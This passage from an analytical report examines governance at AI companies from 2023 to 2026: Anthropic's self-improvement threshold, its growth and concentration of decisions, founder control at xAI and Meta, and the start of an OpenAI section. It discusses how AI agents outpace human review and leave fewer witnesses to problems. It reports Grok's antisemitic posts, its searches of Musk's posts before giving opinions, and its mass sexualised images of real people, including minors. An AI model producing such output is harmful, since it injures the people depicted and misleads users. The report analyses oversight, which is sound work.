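Anthropic's case concerned recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. One way to meet its threshold is for AI to progress at twice its normal rate, at least partly because AI is doing the research. In the policy's example, a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year. At twice that rate, it would make two years' progress in one and grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

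Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The testing organisation METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

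Anthropic had changed the definition one week before that date, shortly before it measured how close it was to the threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The difficulty is believable, since even METR, which had seen the unredacted report, could say only that a crossing was plausible.

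On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Under the policy, meeting the threshold mostly requires Anthropic to do work that it sets itself, including ambitious security research, logs of all critical development activity, and closer checks on its models' behaviour. Whether it must also delay a model depends largely on its own view of how close and how careful its rivals are.

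The announcement fits the theory that people report danger more readily when a report does not stop the company. Legal pressure explains it about equally well, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and American law punishes companies that leave important risks out of a prospectus. That pressure may have done more than the softer policy to make the company candid.

Leaders with discretion can also be more cautious than their rules require. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it may pause whenever it sees fit. On 30 November Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's leaders also have discretion over when such a pause ends.

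Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would require outside testing and limit the speed of self-improvement. He still opposed a general halt, because he thought that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, but he named no test result that would change its mind.

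## 2023 to 2026: how fast growth changes who decides

When Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, it had at most about 300 employees. Three years later it had about 5,300, and its policy still left the final decision on catastrophic risks to the chief executive and one other officer. Growth this fast could leave decisions to a few people at the top who are too busy to explain themselves, or to managers whom nobody has time to supervise.

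### Revenue, staff and founders

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives 2023 headcounts for Anthropic and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) took two later figures for Anthropic from its share sale prospectus. The revenue figures up to 2025 come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and each shows what Anthropic would earn in a year at its pace on the date of the figure.

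| Date | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's revenue, as a yearly rate | Anthropic's co-founders | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | – | 7 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | $87 million | 7 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | 940 | $1 billion | 7 | – |
| End of 2025 | about 2,500 | $9 billion | 7 | – |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | $67 billion | 7 | growing from about 4,000 towards 8,000 |

The 2025 headcount is an estimate that assumes steady growth between the two prospectus figures. The last revenue figure is four times Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026) puts at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Futurum Group warns that Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, which makes its revenue look larger than that of some rivals. The 2026 figure for OpenAI is much less reliable than the others because it comes from a web page about sales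 jobs, ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, which mentions a plan to roughly double the workforce to 8,000 by the end of the year.

Fortune printed two different headcounts for Anthropic that autumn. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, gave 3,500 on 17 October, and Nolan gave more than 5,000 six weeks later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported from the prospectus that Anthropic already had 5,300 employees at the end of September. The lower figure was therefore out of date when it appeared.

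In the summer of 2022, when Anthropic held back Claude, its seven co-founders made up about one in seven of its staff. By September 2026 they made up about one in 760, because the group at the top had stayed the same size while the number of people outside it grew a hundredfold. A small group was therefore already making the major decisions before the company grew, so growth cannot be the reason the group was small.

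Like most large companies, Anthropic has only a few people at the top, but they direct an unusual amount of business through relatively few employees. Its revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the twelve months to September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. At the earlier ratio, Anthropic would have needed about 25,000 people for the same revenue. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) compared ten large media and technology companies, and only the chip maker Nvidia had a higher figure, at $7.2 million.

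### Who answers to whom

Dario Amodei has only one direct subordinate, his chief of staff, Avital Balwit, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg story recounted in 凤凰网科技's *万亿AI巨头的罕见运营模式* (2026). The other executives answer to his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who runs most of the daily business and reports to the board. Sam Altman had about six direct subordinates at OpenAI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said sixty people report to him.

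Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that it is hard to think about strategy with countless small matters to deal with the next day. In the same story, Raffaella Sadun, an economist at Harvard Business School, described companies in general as machines for handling problems, in which junior staff deal with the routine ones and pass the harder ones up. A chief executive can supervise many people if those people are experienced enough to solve the problems in their own areas, but may need to supervise fewer if new and risky problems keep reaching the top.

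Suppose each employee meets five problems a week that need judgement, and managers at each level settle nine in ten of those they receive. In a company of 85 people with one level of managers, about 42 of the 425 problems reach the leaders. In a company of 5,300 with three levels, about 26 of 26,500 do. The leaders now settle 0.1% of the problems instead of 10%. Growth has spread decisions across more people, but managers still send the few they consider most important to the same small group.

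Such a system can fail when a manager mistakes a major decision for a routine one and settles it without telling the leaders. OpenAI's executives made a similar mistake in 2022, when they treated ChatGPT as a minor preview and did not tell the outside directors.

Dario Amodei has only one direct subordinate, so he depends more on what a few people choose to bring him. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, his sister and his chief of staff gain effective control over whatever he has no time to look into. He does not necessarily have less power, since Anthropic's safety policy still requires his approval for its Risk Reports. The organisation chart probably exaggerates his dependence on a few people, because he also works with the other co-founders and hears from employees directly.

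He spends much of his time talking to those employees. In February 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that "a third, maybe 40%" of his time went to making sure Anthropic's culture was good, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. By June, his estimate to Bloomberg was about half. Both are rough estimates, so the share may not have risen. Every two weeks he speaks to the staff for an hour about a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. He also answers questions and posts his thoughts on the company's Slack.

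Amodei told Bloomberg that people hired from big technology companies will copy their old employers unless someone tells them how Anthropic works. Telling them is a deliberate form of founder imprinting. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei says he now finds it nearly impossible to weigh in on every technical and product decision. If thousands of employees start from his assumptions, he rarely needs to. They can act more freely on their own while he keeps much of his influence over what they do.

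### How long the typical employee has been there

A company that grows quickly consists mostly of newcomers. Suppose its headcount grows at a continuous rate *g*, and employees leave at a rate *a* however long they have worked there. Then *s* years ago the headcount was e^(−gs) of what it is today, and a share e^(−as) of those people are still there. The share of today's staff with more than *s* years' service is therefore e^(−(g+a)s), which equals one half when

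s = ln 2/(g + a).

This is the median tenure. If nobody leaves, it is the same as the time in which the headcount doubles.

Anthropic grew from 940 to 5,300 people in 21 months, so its growth rate *g* is ln(5,300/940)/1.75, or about 0.99 a year. With no departures, the median tenure would be about 8.4 months. If people left at a rate of 15% a year, it would fall to about 7.3 months.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated employee tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed this estimate, which is slightly longer than the formula gives even if nobody left. Anthropic may have hired more of its staff in 2025 than steady growth would imply, or Kedrosky may have rounded up.

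Even if growth was uneven, at most 18% of the people at Anthropic in September 2026 could have been there at the end of 2024, and at most 6% in late 2023. If growth was roughly steady, more than two in five joined after February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. Those employees never worked under that commitment, and they know about it mostly from colleagues or from the leaders who withdrew it.

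OpenAI had a similar share of newcomers during its 2023 crisis. It had 375 employees in February and 770 later in the year, so about half of the staff who threatened to leave in November had probably worked there for less than ten months.

Leaders can choose to slow a company's growth. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 800 in the first seven or eight months of that year and had then deliberately slowed its hiring. But the workforce still grew more than fivefold over the next two years.

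### What pulls decisions towards the top

The evidence is strongest for secrecy. Employees cannot object to a plan they have never heard of, and when each team knows only its own part, only the leaders see the whole. Ivan Vendrov, who had a junior job at Anthropic in its early days, describes it today as "a massive organization with many silos and secrets", but he admits in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that he has very little idea what happens there now. Anthropic's safety policy gives firmer evidence. It guarantees that at least 200 employees can read each Risk Report in full, or about 4% of the staff as of September 2026. That guaranteed share halves each time the company doubles in size. Some of this secrecy is justified, because each additional reader might leak details useful to an attacker.

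The speed of growth probably matters too, although the evidence is less direct. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that pace, a board that meets once a quarter is likely to be overloaded in the way Aghion and Tirole described. But executives can also withhold news from directors at a slow-growing company.

The idea that newcomers have little standing is mostly conjecture. Someone hired four months ago has few allies, may not know what the company once promised, and might hesitate to challenge a founder. Newcomers may also have less money at stake. Kedrosky pointed out that early employees may hold stock they received at much lower prices. OpenAI's newcomers did help defeat its board in 2023, but so did nearly everyone else there, so the episode doesn't show whether a newcomer would raise a safety concern that the leaders did not share.

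Founders can also use their prestige to persuade people without giving orders. Vendrov remembers telling an Anthropic co-founder during recruitment that the government would act on AI far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that "They trust me." Vendrov writes that in retrospect this was the moment he decided to join. A recruiter later asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. His story is good evidence that founders could win over a recruit in 2022, but he reconstructed the conversation from memory, and it does not show that anyone deferred to a founder about a dangerous model. Anthropic's founders also have voting power. A company they own was to receive 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

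Money from customers can also strengthen a company's leaders, because they no longer have to ask investors for it. In 2017 OpenAI's founders nearly gave Elon Musk control because they needed his funds. Anthropic lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and in June it had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments.

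But growth also limits those leaders' choices. By October 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend $637 billion on computing, about nine and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Fried points out that these contracts run for years and require minimum payments even if Anthropic doesn't use the computers. If its leaders held back a profitable model for six months, the company would lose the income and still owe much of the cost. They therefore have much less freedom to stop than OpenAI's founders had in 2017, even though they have more freedom from investors.

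### What spreads decisions out

Delegation is the best documented of the forces that spread decisions among more people. Amodei says he cannot follow everything, and Anthropic has hired experienced executives, including a chief financial officer in 2024 and a chief commercial officer in 2025. But this evidence covers ordinary business, and a chief executive can delegate pricing, hiring and most product decisions and still decide whether to release a dangerous model.

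Researchers have a different kind of power because they are hard to replace, according to *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist. It cites an AI technologist who said that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model, and that some of the best were earning $5 million or more a year. The commentary argues that this gives researchers more influence over their employers than other technology workers have, and that they may care more about risks than their leaders do.

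The dispute with Musk in 2017 and the founding of Anthropic are good evidence for the first part. Anthropic's leaders also warned in the company's prospectus that employees might leave if they come to feel it is not living up to its values, as Nolan reported. The second part is weaker, since researchers may use their bargaining power to ask for higher pay, more computers or a faster launch.

The Brookings commentary also concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, because the leaders control the budgets. When people resign over a company's direction, others replace them, "often with similar ideas". So a scarce researcher can have considerable influence over which projects go ahead, but stopping a finished model would take many researchers acting together.

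Open debate inside a company could spread influence more widely, because a junior employee with a good argument might change a leader's mind. Amodei's talks and Slack posts give employees a chance to question him, and he says he avoids "corpo speak" with them. This account is largely his own and includes no example of a release decision that changed because staff objected. Answering every question in public may also make a leader better at persuading staff without making him more open to their arguments. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, so five years of talks and open questions have not been enough on their own to preserve that culture.

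### When AI does work that once needed many people

The forces that spread decisions out all depend on a company needing its staff. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why AI might change this. Large projects have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince those workers that the work is good, or at least acceptable. If AI systems could do the work instead, a small group could carry out a large project without convincing anyone, and a very small number of people within AI companies might end up with great power.

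For AI research, the argument is that automation leaves fewer people to notice and report problems. Many people now help to train and test a major model, and any of them might notice something wrong and tell a director, a regulator or a journalist. Suppose each person who sees a serious problem has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 100 such people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten, it is about 18%. In reality people influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but having fewer witnesses would make a large difference whenever each has only a small chance of speaking up.

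In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published by the company, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 employees' AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. An employee who did nothing but check that work would have ten minutes for each hour of it. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many instead build tools to monitor the agents, so they increasingly see the work through summaries.

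Anthropic also warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with AI agents, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic plans to rely on recursive self-improvement and expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the company has a strong commercial reason to automate the work in which its researchers might notice a danger.

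So far, though, Anthropic's workforce has grown more than fivefold while its agents have taken on more of the work. Automation can give a company a reason to hire more people by making each employee more valuable. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement. Fewer people may therefore be learning the technical work by starting in junior jobs, but those Anthropic hires may be better at questioning what they see. The evidence supports the claim that human attention has become scarce, but it is still a forecast that there will be fewer human witnesses.

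AI could also do some of the checking. A company with thousands of agents could have some of them audit the others, keep records and report problems directly to its board. This might give directors better information than they have had from managers. The audits would work only if the agents were reliable and the company's leaders could not secretly change the agents' instructions. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may find few problems that a single copy would miss.

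80,000 Hours mentions other reasons why power might stay spread out, including strong competition and wide public access to good models. These would help customers and rival companies, but would do little for someone inside a company who wanted to stop a release, because that person relies on being hard to replace. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because nobody else could do their work. If agents could do most of that work, the same threat would probably be much less effective.

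## 2023 to 2026: xAI and Meta, where one founder controls the vote

OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 because he had no votes he could use to replace it. Elon Musk has the votes to replace the board of SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg has the votes to replace Meta's. It is easy to say who formally controls these companies, but often much harder to find out who ordered a particular change to a product.

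### How the two founders hold their majorities

SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, and its Class B shares have ten. Shortly before its shares went on sale in June, SpaceX expected Musk to end up with 82.4% of the votes, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A later filing put his holdings at 48.4% of the shares and more than 85% of the votes on 30 June, according to 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026). The later share count includes options and restricted stock, so the two voting percentages are not strictly comparable. Musk also loses very little control when SpaceX buys companies with new shares. Its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reduced his share of the vote by less than one percentage point.

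Class B holders separately elect 51% of SpaceX's directors, rounded up, which would be five seats on a board of eight. All shareholders together elect the rest, and Musk has a majority of those votes too.

Zuckerberg has more than 61% of Meta's votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, which reproduces a shareholder proposal. Figures from Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026 are roughly consistent with this. Meta (2026) reported that 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million ten-vote Class B shares took part, representing 92.19% of the company's total voting power. corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* put Zuckerberg's holding at about 3.42 billion votes. From these figures, he has about 61% of all votes and had 66% of those at the meeting, although he owns only 13% to 14% of the shares.

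If he voted against every shareholder proposal, one can estimate what the other shareholders wanted.

| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 80% |
| Ending the two share classes | 26.5% | 78% |
| Publishing results by share class | 20.1% | 59% |
| Oversight of data use in AI | 10.2% | 30% |
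| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 19% |
| Tying executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 10% |

Zuckerberg's votes probably defeated the first three proposals, which were about shareholders' own rights. The chatbot and child-safety proposals would have failed even without his votes. Other investors sometimes give such proposals more support. ICCR (2026), a coalition of shareholder activists, reports that the backers of a 2025 human rights proposal calculated that it had won more than 46% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's.

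### What a board can still do

SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk as chief executive, because its charter reserves that decision for Class B holders. Fortune (2026) reported complaints from overseers of several investment funds that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself. SpaceX also planned to use stock exchange exemptions for companies with a controlling shareholder, which let it operate without fully independent committees to set pay and choose directors. The exchange still requires an independent audit committee.

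Other shareholders can do little to pressure the board. To sue on SpaceX's behalf, they must together own 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, whereas shares worth $2 million can be enough at a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware. The same 3% threshold applies to putting a proposal to a vote, and the proposer must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Those holders would have to include Musk, because all other shareholders together have less than 18%.

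Meta's directors have the usual right to dismiss their chief executive. But Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive (Meta (2026)), could elect new directors, who could reappoint him.

Directors of either company can still demand reports, hire outside lawyers or testers, record their objections and resign publicly. These steps work by informing or embarrassing the founder, so they help most when he doesn't know about a danger. Even a founder with every vote depends on his staff for information, as Aghion and Tirole's theory would predict. If safety staff could report directly to the board, their warnings would have a second way to reach him.

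### Musk's case for a "truth-seeking" AI

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. That March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he has often warned that AI could wipe out humanity. In a television interview that April, he proposed a "truth-seeking" AI as a safeguard, arguing that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy people because it would find them interesting. He had also argued that training an AI to be "woke", his word for left-leaning political correctness, amounts to training it to lie, and that a lying AI is deadly.

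On this theory, making a chatbot less "woke" is a safety measure. Someone has to decide which answers are biased and which are merely unwelcome, and at xAI Musk often decided in public. In June 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer false and promised to work on it.

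An incident four months earlier suggests that Musk did not control every change. Grok had briefly ignored sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed Grok's instructions without approval. If Babuschkin was right, one employee could change what Grok told the public without review. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have taken little effort and would not have limited Musk's power.

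### Grok's antisemitic posts and its searches for Musk's opinions

On 6 July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's standing instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Two days later Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line that evening and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

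On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a somewhat different explanation. It said a change to the software around the model had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the posts it answered. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

xAI did not say who had written or approved either set of instructions. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, said that he often showed her messages in which he told xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", a slang word for unafraid to offend. She was in a custody dispute with him when she spoke to the newspaper, as The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* notes. Still, Musk's public complaints about Grok make her account easy to believe.

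Governments did little. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts that had insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. Within a week of the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

On the four-part test, this is fairly good evidence that a founder's beliefs affected safety, though for the worse. Musk had stated his view of "woke" AI years earlier. He also had the authority, since SpaceX says that it, xAI and X were under common control even before the mergers. OpenAI and Google served the same market but did not give their chatbots comparable instructions. The desire for attention could also partly explain the instructions, because provocative replies keep people on X. The evidence links Musk's belief to the instructions but not to the posts, which were the opposite of truth-seeking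 and which xAI had plainly not foreseen.

On 9 July, the day after the posts, xAI released a new model, Grok 4. Users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a contentious subject, such as Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no visible instruction for Grok to do so. xAI said that the model had no opinions of its own, so it had looked for the company's or Musk's. Within a week, xAI instructed Grok to rely on independent analysis instead.

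There is probably no decision here to apply the test to, because nobody seems to have ordered the searches and no regulator seems to have acted on them. But the searches show that a founder's opinions can influence a product's answers without his asking, because the model connects the product with its famous owner.

### The sexualised images of early 2026

In late December 2025, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses. On 28 December it posted an image of two girls, apparently aged between 12 and 16, in sexualised clothing. By 7 January 2026 Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to an analysis cited by Salvaggio (2026). Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that one group of researchers put the total at about 3 million. At 6,700 an hour, that would take about 19 days, so the two estimates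 are roughly compatible. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

xAI at first replied only that "legacy media lies". X's safety team then blamed users, warning that anyone who got Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. His denial doesn't cover pictures of children in underwear or bikinis, which Satter and colleagues describe.

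The first correction to Grok's image generation took more than two weeks and was incomplete. In mid-January, after several countries banned Grok, X announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing where the law forbids them (PBS). xAI was to do the same in its separate Grok app, but The Washington Post found that Americans could still make such images there. In March, Musk gave a general rule for the image tool: "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine" (PC Gamer). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on the platform.

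Nobody has produced an order from Musk to let Grok digitally undress real people. The evidence about his role comes mostly from insiders, whose accounts heise's *Media report* summarises. Two employees said that Musk had pushed to make Grok more popular since leaving his government post in May 2025. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other companies had several dozen safety staff. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

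In *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, Dodds reports that some former employees go further and blame Musk's wish to dominate the market for lewd AI. Former employees may have grievances, but xAI also advertised a "Spicy" mode, so sexual content was clearly part of its plan. It is unclear whether Musk or his managers knowingly accepted the danger to real people or failed to take the warnings seriously.

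Musk clearly had the authority to stop the feature. It is harder to show that his beliefs about AI safety influenced the decision, because liking provocative products is not such a belief. If anything, his warnings of extinction would lead us to expect a much larger safety team. Commercial pressure to catch up with bigger rivals explains the decision fairly well, though those rivals also wanted more users and, according to heise, typically had strict rules on such images. The case is good evidence that xAI's leadership made a difference, though not that Musk's fears about AI were the reason.

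Regulators opened investigations quickly but have been slow to finish them. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, began investigating X on 12 January 2026. The investigation was still open on 14 October (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026), when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting (Digital Policy Alert). It never covered xAI itself, because British law gave Ofcom limited power over images made by a standalone chatbot (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). In July, Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, 2026).

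The European Commission had not reached a decision by early December. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". In France, Musk ignored a legal summons in April.

SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). It also set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). That is less than 1% of the $74.4 billion that SpaceX expected to raise from its share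 sale.

### Zuckerberg's case for open models

Meta's most consequential release decisions are about whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run and alter it on their own computers. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, including a version with 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that open models are safer because many outsiders can examine them, and that wide access prevents a few companies from holding all the power. He also said that Meta loses little by giving its models away, because it doesn't sell access to them, and that it wanted to avoid depending on a rival's AI as it already depended on Apple's phones.

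The main objection to publishing models is that nobody can recall them. Users can strip out a model's safeguards, and a company that discovers a danger later can only warn people. Zuckerberg had partly allowed for this in a podcast interview in April 2024, when he said that Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities changed so much that continuing would be irresponsible.

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open. He also told investors that some models were too large for most outsiders to use, so sharing them might mainly help competitors. By then Meta had published the weights of two Llama 4 models but not those of the largest, Behemoth. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

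Zuckerberg stated his belief in openness before the release, had the votes to act on it, and published the model, which OpenAI and Google would not do with their best ones. The case fails on the last condition because his safety reasons and his business reasons supported the same choice in both years, so one cannot tell which mattered more. Openness suited Meta while it was trying to weaken companies that sold access to their models, and secrecy suited it once it was spending enormous sums to catch up with them. A better test would be a model that Meta could profitably publish but thought dangerous.

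### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. Meta removed the examples after Reuters asked about them.

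Documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, made public in January 2026, show that Meta's child-safety staff objected in early 2024 to romantic chatbots that minors could use or that posed as minors. According to notes of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted to be less restrictive than staff had proposed and to stress choice and non-censorship. In a later message, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed to let parents switch the chatbots off, and that the managers in charge had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

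These are other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted. Meta replied that the state had picked documents selectively, and that the same documents showed he had directed that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. Both accounts can be true, because a ban on explicit conversations would still allow romantic ones. The documents do not show that he read or approved the rules that Reuters later published.

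After the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about chatbots and children from seven companies, including Meta and xAI. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its chatbot characters while it built a new version with parental controls. Its staff had first objected about two years earlier. On 24 March the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety while sexual predators targeted children on its platforms, according to ICCR (2026). The penalty concerned the platforms' safety in general, not the chatbot rules.

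If the documents are accurate, the decision on parental controls partly passes the test. Zuckerberg had publicly defended free expression since at least 2019, he had the authority, and his safety staff would have decided otherwise. But Meta was also competing with companion apps popular with teenagers, and looser rules make a chatbot more engaging, so a manager with no views on censorship might have made the same choice.

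### Whether a single controller corrects mistakes faster

Defenders of founder control argue that one person can reverse a bad decision at once, while a board must first call a meeting, hear the executives and agree. The argument is a strong one for AI products. At 6,700 images an hour, a week's delay would have meant about 1.1 million more images. xAI removed the line in Grok's instructions within hours of the antisemitic posts, and no board could have acted much faster.

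Speed helps only if the founder agrees that there is a mistake. Suppose he ends a harmful feature after one day if he agrees, and otherwise keeps it for 30 days until outside pressure forces him to stop. If he agrees with probability *q*, the feature lasts on average

q·1 + (1 − q)·30 = 30 − 29q days.

A board that always takes seven days would do better unless *q* is above 23/29, or about 79%. The numbers are invented, and a real board might also fail to see the problem, but the example fits the contrast between xAI's two scandals. Nobody at the company defended the praise of Hitler, but Musk disputed the reports about images of minors and kept a permissive rule for adults. An executive without majority control could also have removed the antisemitic instructions that evening, so Musk's voting control contributed little to the quick correction.

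A controlling founder can also accept a loss that would get another chief executive dismissed. Zuckerberg could withdraw a popular chatbot against the wishes of every other shareholder, and they would bear most of the loss. If the decision reduced Meta's value by $1 billion, his shares would lose about $135 million. If SpaceX lost the same amount, Musk's shares would lose about $484 million. His larger stake gives him more reason to avoid losses, but also more reason to care about lawsuits.

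Investors have often done well under such founders. Among American listings since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Founders of unusually promising companies can probably insist on keeping control, so the gap may reflect which companies have such shares rather than the effect of the shares. Share prices are also weak evidence of willingness to give up profit for safety. Meta made the clearest such sacrifice at either company when it suspended teenagers' access, and it did so when a trial was only days away.

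## 2024 to 2026: OpenAI after Altman's return

When Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, its board was mostly new and could still dismiss him. In March 2024 he rejoined the board, which also added three new members. That spring OpenAI had to choose several times between safety work and faster products.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the next four years.

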